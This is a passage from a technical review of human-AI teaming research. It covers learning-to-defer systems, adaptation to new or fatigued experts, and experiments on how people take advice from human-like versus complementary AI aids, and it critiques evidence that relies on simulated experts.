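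These experiments are a useful check on L2CU because they used the real CIFAR-10H labels. The AI alone scored 97.4% and individual people 95.1%. With one person's label, a version of LECOMH reached 97.8%, and with up to three it reached 98.8%. One real person added 0.4 points to an AI about as good as L2CU's, whereas one simulated person apparently added 2.1. The systems differ in other ways, including the type of classifier, so the simulated labels may not explain the whole difference.

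For the same reasons, L2CU's narrow lead in its own comparison means little. It scored 99.3% on CIFAR-10H, against 98.9% for LECODU and 98.8% for LECOMH, but it worked with one simulated user at a time, while the other two systems worked with up to three real users. In the simulated CIFAR-10 experiment, L2CU also scored higher than L2D-Pop (94.7%) and EA-L2D (82.0%), two systems that defer to new users.

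LECOMH's best score on Chaoyang was 99.8%. This is less remarkable than it looks because the system could consult all three pathologists whose majority vote defined the right answers.

A later system from Surrey, CL2DC, does take account of who each person is. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024). For each image, CL2DC either uses the AI's prediction, passes the case to a particular expert, or combines that expert's label with the AI's prediction. The researchers compared its accuracy with LECODU's, averaged over different shares of cases that the AI handled alone. With real experts' labels, CL2DC scored 88.9 against LECODU's 85.7 on Chaoyang, 91.5 against 88.2 on chest X-rays, and 85.3 against 82.5 on MiceBone, a set of images labelled by eight people.

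These gains of about 3 points are better evidence than L2CU's results for using individual information, because the errors are ones that real people made on those particular images. But the gains don't all come from adjusting to a given person's mistakes. CL2DC can also choose whom to ask, and one of the Chaoyang pathologists is right 99% of the time, while the other two score 91% and 88%. On MiceBone, all eight annotators score between 84% and 86%, so no one stands out and the gain may come more from knowing who is good at which images.

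CL2DC has a separate option for each expert it trained with. If an expert leaves, CL2DC loses that option, and it has no option for a new expert.

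## Deferring to experts the system has not met before

L2CU combines the user's label with the AI's prediction on every item. In learning to defer, either the AI or an expert decides each item alone, so the expert sees only the items the system passes on. This saves the expert's time, but the system can't correct the expert's answer as a combined model can. Learning to defer also differs from the common arrangement in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

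CL2DC, which can both combine and defer, has no option for an expert who joins after training. Several groups have tried to remove this restriction by describing each new expert with a few labels. In simulations, this helps most when experts have very different skills, but there is still little evidence from real people.

### The loss and the rule

A deferral system has a classifier and a rule that decides who answers. For an item x of true class y, write f for the classifier's label and h for the expert's. Let r be 1 if the rule passes the item to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. Then

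loss = (1 − r) × [f ≠ y] + r × [h ≠ y]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The system pays for the mistakes of whoever decides. The best rule passes an item on when

P(h = y | x) ≥ P(f = y | x)

or in words, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

This loss changes in jumps, so the usual gradient-based training can't minimise it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth loss that treats "ask the expert" as one more class. If q is the probability that the network gives to each option, the loss for one training item is

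−log q(y) − [h = y] × log q(ask)

The first term rewards the network for finding the true class, and the second rewards it for asking the expert when the expert was right. When the loss is at its minimum, the ratio of q(ask) to q(k) equals the ratio of the expert's chance of being right to the probability of class k. Choosing the largest output therefore applies the rule above.

Later work extends the loss to several experts. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, give each expert a separate cost, which can reflect both the expert's errors and the price of consulting them. But each expert needs a separate output, which a new expert does not have. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, report that existing losses for several experts also suppress rare specialists and perform worse as more experts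 are added.

### Why the average expert misleads the rule

A developer could avoid this problem by fitting the rule to an average expert, but in the worked example such a rule sends A the wrong items. It is based on the average annotator, who correctly labels 80% of items in each confusable class.

- If the classifier is right 70% of the time within the pairs, the average-expert rule passes planes to A, who gets only 40% of them right.
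- If the classifier is right 85% of the time, the rule keeps the horses, which A would always label correctly.

Under a rule based on A's own record, the classifier labels the planes and birds, and A labels the horses, deer, trucks and cars. With either classifier, this rule is 6 points more accurate than the average-expert rule. Using A's own matrix instead of the pooled one to combine the labels gives the same gain.

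Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) produced the same failure in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, using a simulation with three clusters of points. The class was obvious in two clusters, but in the third the classifier could only guess between two classes. The simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. Their average accuracy of 59% beats a coin toss, so the average-expert rule sent ambiguous points even to the expert who was almost always wrong. It also sent too few of them to the best expert. Averaging doesn't explain this second mistake, because a 59% average should make the rule defer every ambiguous point, whichever expert is available. The cause was presumably an imperfect fit.

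### Adapting to an expert from 50 labels

Tailor and colleagues propose L2D-Pop, a system that estimates the chance that the current expert is right. The expert first labels a small set of items with known answers, called a context set. For example, a radiologist might diagnose a few old cases before starting a shift.

They tried two ways of using these labels. The first trains the deferral rule for the average expert and then fine-tunes it on the newcomer's labels. The second uses a neural process, a type of network that learns from many experts how to adapt to a new one. It turns each context item, with its true label and the expert's label, into a list of numbers and averages the lists into a description of the expert. The deferral rule receives this description along with the item to be classified, so it needs no further training for a new expert. When an expert had supplied no labels,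 the second method kept almost 99% of the items for the classifier.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, HAM10000 (a set of skin-lesion images), and a set of traffic-sign photographs. Context sets had 140 labels for HAM10000 and 50 for each of the other two datasets. The experts were all simulated. Each was always right on one class, or on five for traffic signs. On any other class, the expert gave the right answer with probability p and otherwise picked a class at random. Tailor and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.95.

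When p was low, L2D-Pop was clearly more accurate than the average-expert rule, mainly because it chose better items to pass on. Suppose p is 0.1 and the classifier's top prediction for a CIFAR-10 photograph is "cat", with a probability of 50%. An expert who is perfect on cats has a 60% chance of being right, so the system should pass the photograph to them. The average expert has a 27% chance, so an average-expert rule would leave it to the classifier. L2D-Pop's advantage shrank as p rose, and the neural process gained more than fine-tuning did.

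A higher p makes the experts more accurate as well as more alike. On CIFAR-10, their overall accuracy is 27% when p is 0.1 and 96% when p is 0.95. The real CIFAR-10H workers averaged about 95%, which corresponds to a p of about 0.94, near the end of the range where adaptation helped least. Real workers could still differ from one another in more complicated ways than the simulated experts do, but the large gains come from simulated experts who are wrong about most photographs.

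The experts in the test also weren't very new, since half of them had appeared in training. Each CIFAR-10 expert is perfect on one class, so there are only ten possible kinds for any value of p, and even a newly drawn expert often had the same skills as one from training. The traffic-sign test is more demanding because each expert is perfect on five classes, which can be combined in many ways.

In another experiment, Tailor and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, into 20 broad ones and simulated experts who knew only some of the narrow classes within a broad one. A confusion matrix for the 20 broad classes can't show which narrow classes an expert knows, just as A's matrix couldn't show that A mislabelled only the planes photographed from below. Adding an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to context items that resemble the present one,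 improved the results.

### A Bayesian description of the expert

The EA-L2D system describes each expert with a Bayesian model that can include prior knowledge about experts in general. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested it on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, HAM10000, breast ultrasound and blood cells. When experts were highly diverse, it improved on the next best method by 1–16% for experts seen in training and by 4–28% for unseen ones.

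The team has since revised the method and renamed it Identity-Free Deferral. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) argues that earlier systems learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. If most of the training experts were good at recognising dogs, for example, the rule might learn to pass every dog image to the expert, whoever that is. The new version hides class names from the rule and gives it information such as the classifier's confidence in its top class and the expert's estimated skill on that class. The rule therefore treats a dog and a plane alike if these figures are the same.

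A Bayesian estimate shows why a few labels can be enough. Suppose that experts are typically right on 80% of planes, and that the system gives this prior belief the weight of ten labels, eight right and two wrong. A labels five planes and gets two right. The estimate of A's skill becomes (8 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 67%, which is far above the true 40% but below the classifier's 70%, so the system correctly classifies the planes itself. The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the classifier's confidence, and deferral requires only one accuracy figure per class, whereas combining labels requires the whole confusion matrix. With only five planes, however, there is a 32% chance that A gets at least three right, which would raise the estimate to 73% or more and lead to the wrong decision.

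Hiding the classes should help most with experts who differ from those in training, and Strong and colleagues report gains with such experts. But the expert's profile stays the same for every item, so it can't capture the differences within a class that L2D-Pop's attention mechanism can detect. The revised paper also reports better results on ImageNet-16H with real annotators, an exception to the reliance on simulated experts.

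However, Pitawela and colleagues independently compared the methods in a simulated CIFAR-10 experiment and found that EA-L2D was less accurate than both L2D-Pop and the users alone. They used the earlier version of EA-L2D and a different kind of simulated user, so the result doesn't settle which method is better, but it suggests that the ranking depends heavily on how researchers simulate the experts.

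### Labels from experts, and labels that define the truth

Training these systems takes labels from many experts as well as from the newcomer. Pitawela and colleagues object that L2D-Pop assumes every training expert labels every item. L2D-Pop's loss function does allow different experts to label different items, but complete labels are harder to get from real experts than from simulated ones.

One remedy is to generate the missing labels. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses meta-learning to produce synthetic labels for each expert from a few real ones. A deferral system trained on these labels performed nearly as well as an ideal baseline and worked for unseen experts.

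*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral rule by using conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If several labels remain possible, the system picks the expert best suited to tell them apart. For example, it might send a photograph that could show a plane or a bird to an expert who is good at distinguishing the two. In tests with little expert data, the method matched or outperformed learned rules while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. It also requires no retraining when the experts change.

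All of these methods need labels that show when an expert is right. If the "true" labels are really consensus labels, the consensus problem returns. A perfect expert judged against the majority votes on the CIFAR-10N photographs would appear to be wrong on 9% of them. A classifier that had learned the majority's mistakes could agree with the majority more often than the expert does, and the system would then have no reason to consult the expert, who could correct those mistakes.

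### Experts who come and go

In hospitals and moderation teams, the available experts change with each shift, and the system may find out only whether the answer it chose was right. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) designed a method for these conditions in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. It chooses among the experts on duty and sometimes makes a random choice to gather information. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method's expected excess loss over the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of items. The bound on the average excess per item therefore halves when T grows eightfold. However, the method is less suited to new experts than to absent ones, because it uses a fixed roster with separate weights for each expert.

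Forecasting systems can use both shared and individual information. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) correct an expert's predictable errors before using the answer. Suppose a forecaster is on average 3 degrees too high, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10 before correction and 1 after it. A system whose own average squared error is 4 should ignore the raw forecast but would benefit from the corrected one.

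The method learns one correction from all experts and another from each expert's own history, then mixes them. The two start with equal weight, and the weights shift towards whichever has worked better for that expert. The shared correction can therefore help with a newcomer's answers, while someone with unusual errors gradually gets an individual correction. The system favours asking experts whose potential is still uncertain, so that it doesn't give up on a useful one before it has learned the correction. On four test streams, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. However, it predicts numbers, and it learns the true outcome every time, which is realistic for tomorrow's temperature but not for most diagnoses.

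Experts can also differ in what information helps them. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses an expert and a source of information together. Suppose one doctor errs on 20% of cases without the patient's history and 18% with it, while another errs on 25% without it and 10% with it. If obtaining the history carries a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of error, the best choice is the second doctor with the history, for a total of 15 points. A system that compared the doctors without the history would choose the first. The training procedure gives each source it obtains to every expert and records the results, which is easy when the experts are AI models but laborious when they are people.

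### People whose skill changes

L2D-Pop and EA-L2D treat an expert's skill as fixed once they have described it, but people tire, and they improve with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues also found nine CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Some of these falls may be due to chance. A worker with a constant accuracy of 85% would show a fall this large in about one session in fifty, and there were 2,571 workers.

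For each of three annotators, the researchers trained deferral systems on simulated experts whose accuracy changed over the session as the annotator's had. Taking time into account raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from zero. The replay isn't a fully independent test, because each annotator's accuracy curve came from the same 200 answers that were replayed. A system can therefore benefit from chance changes in accuracy that wouldn't recur in the annotator's next session.

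Most of the gain came from knowing the curve in advance. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.4 points. The method therefore suits a familiar expert with a regular pattern of fatigue, but the system has no such curve for a newcomer. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly, and the system gets feedback only on items it passes to the expert. If it stops consulting a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional item to check.

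## Human-like and complementary decision aids: an experiment with 901 people

Outside deferral systems, a person usually makes the final decision, so a correct answer from the AI helps only if the person accepts it. This could be a problem for an AI that is strongest where people are weakest, because its advice will often contradict what seems obvious to them.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to such advice. Participants were more likely to change their answer when the aid that contradicted them made typical human errors. But an aid with the opposite errors contradicted them much more often and improved their accuracy slightly more.

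### Eighteen artificial advisers

The experiment had three yes-or-no tasks with 50 items each. Participants judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicted from a criminal record whether the defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or predicted from a summary of a speed date whether one person wanted to see the other again.

To find out which items were hard, the researchers first asked 305 people, about 100 per task, to answer without advice. They were right 72% of the time about ages and 59% of the time on each of the other tasks. Every task had items that nearly everyone got right and items that most people got wrong.

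Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then made artificial decision aids by reversing some of the correct answers. The human-like aids were wrong on the items people found hardest, the complementary aids on the items people found easiest, and a third kind on random items. Each kind came in two levels of accuracy, which made 18 aids across the three tasks. The more accurate aids were right 84% of the time. The others were as accurate as the majority vote in the first survey, which was right on 76% of the ages, 60% of the defendants and 64% of the dates.

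At the lower level, the human-like aid was wrong exactly where the majority was wrong. It therefore gave the majority's answer to every question, which made it in effect a perfect model of the consensus label.

In the main experiment, 596 people each worked with one aid. They answered each item, saw the aid's answer, and then made a final decision, an arrangement psychologists call a judge-advisor system. Recording both of a person's answers shows what the advice changed. Participants practised on 25 items and saw the right answer after each one, so they could learn where the aid was reliable. They then answered 25 more without feedback, gaining 10 cents for each right answer and losing 10 cents for each wrong one.

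### How often people followed the advice

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Complementary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Person then switched to the advice | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to accept opposing advice from a human-like aid than from a complementary one. However, the complementary aids gave opposing advice more than twice as often, so they changed more answers overall. Agreement with the aid rose by 14 points after participants saw complementary advice and by 10 points after they saw human-like advice. Both differences were statistically significant.

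The type of error affected the uptake of opposing advice nearly as much as the number of errors did. After adjustment for the task, the phase and the aid's accuracy, participants followed opposing advice about 15 percentage points more often when the aid's errors were human-like than when they were complementary. They followed it 18 points more often with the more accurate aids, which were right 17 points more often on average.

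Participants also preferred the human-like aids. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the human-like aids 0.70 for usefulness and 0.57 for predictability on average, and the complementary aids 0.30 and 0.01. They estimated that the human-like aids were right 74% of the time and the complementary aids 68%. Both were actually right about 75% of the time, so participants underestimated the complementary aids.

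Participants rated the random aids about as useful and accurate as the human-like aids, so the complementary aids seem to have been rated lower because they made obvious mistakes. But participants accepted opposing advice from the random aids much less often than from the human-like ones, and perceived usefulness can't explain that difference.

Part of the explanation may be which people the advice contradicted. Someone who disagrees with a human-like aid has often given an answer that few others would give, and may already be unsure of it. A complementary aid mostly contradicts popular answers. People might therefore be easier to persuade when they disagree with the human-like aid, even if they trust both aids equally. The 84% versions of the two aids gave the same correct answer on 34 of the 50 items, so comparing uptake on those items alone would help separate these explanations. Grgić-Hlača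 and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Earlier research on advice gives some reason to expect that similarity matters. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes evidence that people prefer advisers who resemble them, perhaps because they assume that similar people reason as they do. However, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found no significant difference in how much people relied on panels of AI advisers with and without a human-like presentation, so a human-like appearance may not be enough.

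### What the advice did for accuracy

The effect on accuracy depends on how often people accept right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls these rates the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and uses them in a formula for the accuracy of the team:

accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the person right) × (1 − false alarm rate) + P(only the AI right) × hit rate

The original formula multiplies the two partners' accuracies to get these probabilities, which assumes that the partners err independently. The aids in this experiment were designed to violate that assumption, but the probabilities can be estimated directly from the published figures if about the same number of people used each aid.

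| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Complementary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the aid right | 19% | 28% | 34% |
| Only the person right | 7% | 16% | 22% |
| Person's accuracy before advice | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Person's accuracy after advice | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Best possible accuracy | 82% | 92% | 98% |

The estimated gain was 6.5 points with the human-like aids and 9.5 with the complementary ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found a slightly larger gain with the complementary aids, but the difference was only borderline significant and they describe this analysis as exploratory. The aids differed much more clearly in how much of the best possible accuracy participants reached, which was about 85% with the human-like aids and 75% with the complementary ones. The best possible accuracy is the share of items on which at least one partner was right.

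Averaged over all conditions, neither kind of team was more accurate than its aid, which was right about 75% of the time. Some teams with less accurate aids may still have been more accurate than either the person or the aid alone.

These figures suggest that the complementary aids would not have helped more if people had trusted them more. If participants had accepted the complementary aids' right and wrong advice at the same rates as the human-like aids' advice, the gain would have been 8.5 points instead of 9.5, because the harm from accepting more wrong advice would have outweighed the benefit of accepting more right advice.

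In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' regression, participants were 24 points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice from the complementary aids, compared with 13 points for the human-like aids. The gap was also significantly larger for the complementary aids than for the random ones. This suggests that similarity affected how well people told good advice from bad, although the researchers conclude that it did not. The difference makes sense because the complementary aids gave wrong advice only on easy items, where most people could see that it was wrong.

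### Similar to the typical person

The human-like aids made the errors of the typical person in the first survey, which were not necessarily those of the person using them. If someone like A in the worked example makes mistakes that others don't, an aid modelled on the majority would contradict them on those items. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to an AI that shares their individual mistakes.

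The data could provide a partial answer. Participants gave a first answer to every item, so the researchers could measure how closely each person's errors in the practice phase matched the aid's. They could then test whether people whose errors matched more closely accepted more opposing advice in the paid phase.

### When the AI repeats what a person already knows

Advice can also mislead people by agreeing with their mistakes. The participant's first answer and the aid's answer were both wrong on about 18% of items with the human-like aids, compared with 2% with the complementary aids. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not measure confidence in each answer, but *More Isn't Always Better* found that people consistently became more confident after consulting AI advisers.

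WebWire's press release of 30 November 2026, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes an MIT study of people who treat an AI's repetition of their own evidence as a second opinion. In the study, Kong and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and estimate that people give an AI's evidence about 0.29 of its proper weight.

An example from an earlier paper by the same team (Amin and colleagues) shows why it matters. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do so independently, it rises to 83%, but if the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan, it stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the AI's flag for independent confirmation might treat every patient both had flagged, though only about one in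 fifteen would have the disease.

Kong and colleagues model evidence as a collection of cues, such as the features of a scan. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores it completely decides by the sign of

(log-odds from own evidence) + trust × (log-odds from the AI's evidence)

where a trust of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. Someone who allowed for the overlap would give both terms less weight when the partners are equally capable, because each contains some of the same cues.

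Their formulas show when this mistake matters. One example is a person who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, and who trusts the AI fully but ignores a 90% overlap.

- If the AI alone is right less than 77% of the time, its advice makes the person less accurate.
- Between 77% and 81%, the team outperforms both partners.
- Above 81%, the AI does better alone.

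If the overlap is 50%, advice never hurts, and the team outperforms both partners until the AI reaches 86%. Some distrust can also protect people, since halving the trust in the first example lowers the point at which advice starts to help from 77% to 74%.

Even with complete overlap, the least helpful AI in this example would reduce the person's accuracy only from 80% to 78.6%. Double-counting can do more damage when one answer is much rarer than the other, as with the disease. In the model, a team can do worse than both partners when one answer is rarer, but not when both are equally common. This qualifies the press release's statement that high overlap and correlation neglect make a team worse than either partner alone.

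The evidence from real people, which is mostly about something else, consists of the 2,199 multiple-choice answers described earlier, given by 315 online workers in an existing dataset called ChatBench. Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Across the two language models, the overlap was about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and zero in moral reasoning. For people with as little trust as these workers, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds 86%.

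The data also provide little evidence about how aware the workers were of the overlap. Two methods estimated their awareness at 0.3 and 1, on a scale from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full awareness). Kong and colleagues could reject complete neglect but little else. Their clearest empirical result is that workers gave the AI too little weight. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they followed it 70% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulated rule described earlier.

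Correlation neglect may still be common elsewhere. A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes it as a bias they found in their own research. But the harm that the press release presents as a key finding comes from the model, and the workers in ChatBench did not experience it.

### How differently people take advice

All these results describe average behaviour, but some people accept advice much more readily than others. In *Mix and Match*, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to represent these differences with a few types of decision-maker.

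In their model, a person first forms an independent judgement. They average their own confidence in the AI's recommendation with the AI's stated confidence, then compare the expected value of accepting the recommendation with that of rejecting it. The types differ in how heavily they penalise a wrong decision and how sensitive they are to the difference in expected value. The researchers fitted the model to data from earlier experiments in which laypeople predicted loan defaults, diabetes or income with an AI's help.

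| Task | Type | Share | Penalty for error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 26% | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| | II | 74% | 0.92 | 4.72 |
| Loans | I | 29% | 0.44 | 3.24 |
| | II | 38% | 0.52 | 4.73 |
| | III | 33% | 0.66 | 7.25 |
| Income | I | 13% | 0.61 | 1.83 |
| | II | 87% | 0.93 | 4.40 |

Type I is the least cautious in every task. It is more likely than Type II to accept a recommendation even when the combined confidence is below 50%. Types with a higher penalty also have a higher sensitivity, so small changes in confidence near 50% affect their decisions more.

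The model gave better probabilities for people's decisions than six simpler or more standard methods, wherever the comparison was possible. It was less consistently better at predicting the decision itself. It was right 77.0% of the time on diabetes, compared with 75.4% for the next best method, but other methods did slightly better on loans and income.

This doesn't establish that knowing the individual helps. Lu and colleagues tried between two and six types but don't report a version with only one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having several types. The types also apply to decisions rather than people, so the same person can use different types on different items. To predict a new decision, the model uses training data on similar items with similar AI advice, not the person's history. The shares in the table are therefore closer to shares of decisions than shares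 of people.

The model can also estimate what people would have decided without AI, even when it has learned only from their assisted decisions. On the loan and diabetes tasks, these estimates were about as accurate as those of models trained on unassisted decisions, and more accurate when unassisted decisions were scarce. This may be a more useful result for personalised systems, because a confusion matrix of a person's own errors requires unassisted labels, and someone who uses an AI every day produces few of them.

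### What this means for an AI that imitates its user

An imitation model takes similarity further than the human-like aids did. Its user might find it very predictable and readily accept its advice when it disagreed with them, but that advice would have little value. The model that imitates A in the worked example contradicts A on only 8% of photographs, and A is right about all of them. If A accepted this advice as often as participants accepted wrong advice from the human-like aids, A's accuracy would fall from 88% to about 85%. The model would also agree with all of A's mistakes, which could make A more confident in them.

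By contrast, an AI that is always right about planes and birds, and advises A only on those, would contradict A on 12% of photographs. Even if A accepted this advice only 36% of the time, as participants did with correct advice from the complementary aids, A's accuracy would rise to about 92%. An AI can therefore be more useful than a human-like aid even if it is less persuasive.

The mistakes that made the complementary aids unpopular may also be avoidable. The experiment held accuracy fixed, so an aid that was right on more of the hard items had to be wrong on more of the easy ones. Real systems don't face such a strict trade-off. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also suggest that a system could choose when to give advice, based on whether most people are likely to agree with it. If the complementary aids had given no advice on the easy items they got wrong, the estimated gain would have risen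 from 9.5 points to about 12, even with no change in how readily people accepted the rest of their advice.

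## Dog breeds and objects: imitating the person or filling the gaps

The advice experiment used artificial aids whose errors the researchers chose by hand. A developer training a real AI faces a similar choice if the AI can't be good at everything. The AI can concentrate on the cases people find hard, or match their answers on the cases they feel sure about, which may make them more willing to take its advice.

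Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that a single model can't both imitate people and fill their gaps well, and they propose switching between two models. (Hasan Amin works at Purdue University and is not the Amin of the MIT research on double-counting.) In their simulation, switching produced the most accurate team, but that team was 7.5 points less accurate than its own AI. People did worse with the AI trained to agree with them than with no AI.

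### Training an AI for the team

Developers usually make a classifier as accurate as possible and only then decide how people will use it. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, instead trained the classifier together with the rule that decides when to ask a person. Write y for the true class, m for the classifier's probabilities, h for the person's label and q for the rule's tendency to ask, between 0 and 1. Training minimises

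loss = ℓ(y, q × h + (1 − q) × m) + c × q

where ℓ penalises wrong predictions and c is the cost of asking. If q is close to 1 for some kind of image, the classifier's mistakes on those images barely affect the loss, so training improves the classifier elsewhere. A second version of the method estimates how useful the person's label would be before asking for it, and trains with a loss of the same form.

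One task was to sort galaxies into five classes. As in L2CU, the target y was a consensus label, in this case from more than 30 volunteers, and h was a single volunteer's label. The other task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. For this task, h came from a randomly chosen member of a panel of pathologists working under time pressure.

About two-thirds of the pathologists' errors were in a group containing only a tenth of the slides. A classifier trained on its own got 29% of that group wrong. The jointly trained classifier got the whole group right, but made more mistakes on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. Complementarity requires this kind of shift, but the evidence is slight because the group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides and the total loss fell by only 2%.

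Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training helps most when the classifier is simple, because a simple classifier has to make mistakes on some inputs. In the second version of the method, joint training reduced the loss on galaxies by an average of 39% for one-layer networks and 9% for two-layer ones. In the first version, however, the two-layer network gained more.

In that system, the AI decides when to involve the person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who sees the AI's recommendation and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. A rational person who is right with probability a accepts the recommendation if the AI's confidence is at least

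a − λ / (1 + β)

In the main tests, the person was always right, β was 1 and λ was 0.5, so the threshold was 75%. Below that confidence, the person solves the task and earns 0.5 whatever the AI recommended. Losing accuracy on doubtful cases can therefore be worthwhile if it produces more answers that are both confident and correct.

Training the AI to maximise the team's earnings worked on an artificial dataset, where a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% but the team's earnings rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per decision. On all four real datasets, which concerned credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the team's earnings fell. One reason is that training maximised the earnings implied by the AI's confidence. A correct recommendation at 80% confidence counted as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, but a person who accepted it would earn 1. On one of the credit datasets, the AI learned to give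 low confidence in every case, so the person solved them all and earned 0.5 per decision, compared with 0.575 when using the most accurate AI.

The most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best teammate, but these experiments didn't find a reliable way to train a better one. Neither method adapted to a particular person. Wilder and colleagues drew labels from a pool of people, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that the person was equally accurate on every case.

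Kong and colleagues give another reason to train an AI to improve the team's accuracy. In their model of double-counting, an AI that supplies evidence the person lacks can make the team more accurate without being more accurate itself. Scaling up the AI may not achieve this. If a larger AI picks up more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays the same on average.

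### When trust depends on agreement

Amin and colleagues add trust to the problem. They assume that people ignore the AI when they are confident about a case, and that when they are unsure, their probability of following it equals how often it agrees with them on the cases they are confident about. If the AI agrees with someone on 80% of those cases, they have an 80% chance of following it on each case they are unsure about, and otherwise use their own judgement.

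Let p be the share of cases on which the person is confident and e their error rate on those cases. On the other cases, let u be the person's error rate and c the AI's. Finally, let d be the rate at which the AI disagrees with the person on the confident cases. An unsure person follows the AI with probability 1 − d, so their error rate on those cases is (1 − d)c + du. The team's overall error rate is therefore

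p × e + (1 − p) × [c + d(u − c)]

Subtracting this from the person's own error rate gives the benefit of having the AI:

(1 − p) × (1 − d) × (u − c)

The benefit depends on the product of agreement (1 − d) and the AI's advantage on the difficult cases (u − c), so a high value of one produces little benefit if the other is low. If the AI is worse than the person on those cases, the benefit is negative, and more agreement increases the harm.

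Suppose a person is confident about half of the cases and right on 90% of them, but right on only 50% of the rest. Alone, they are right 70% of the time. The examples below show how the team would do with different hypothetical AIs.

| AI | Agreement on confident cases | Accuracy on unsure cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating | 100% | 40% | 65% |
| Complementary | 50% | 90% | 80% |
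| Compromise | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Two specialists | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The compromise is better than either extreme. Raising its accuracy on the unsure cases to 90% would not help if agreement fell to 60%, because the team would still score 82%. If agreement fell further, the team would do worse.

Strangely, the model also implies that an AI can help the team by repeating the person's mistakes. An AI that was always right would disagree with this person on 10% of the confident cases, and the team would score 92.5%. If the AI deliberately repeated the person's mistakes on those cases, the team would score 95%, which is the highest score possible because the person never accepts a correction when confident. The perfect AI would score 100% if the person let it decide every case.

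### What the trade-off theorem proves

The theorem is about a small adjustment that makes a model agree more with the person on the confident cases. It gives a minimum for how much the model's loss on the unsure cases rises per unit of improvement in agreement. This minimum increases with the model's distance from the best complementary model and grows without limit as the model approaches the one that agrees best.

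The proof assumes that there are two possible labels and that the model is trained with logistic loss, a standard choice, plus a penalty on large parameters. It also assumes that the two goals pull the model in opposite directions near the point of best agreement, which can be true only when the model approaches that point from the complementary model's side.

The loss on the unsure cases can rise without limit per unit of disagreement removed, even though the total rise is limited. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, x, with a loss of x² for disagreement and (1 − x)² on the unsure cases. As x falls, the second loss rises (1 − x)/x times as fast as the first one falls. This ratio is 1 at x = 0.5, 9 at x = 0.1 and 99 at x = 0.01. It grows because there is almost no disagreement left to remove, and moving from x = 0.1 to 0 raises the second loss only from 0.81 to 1.

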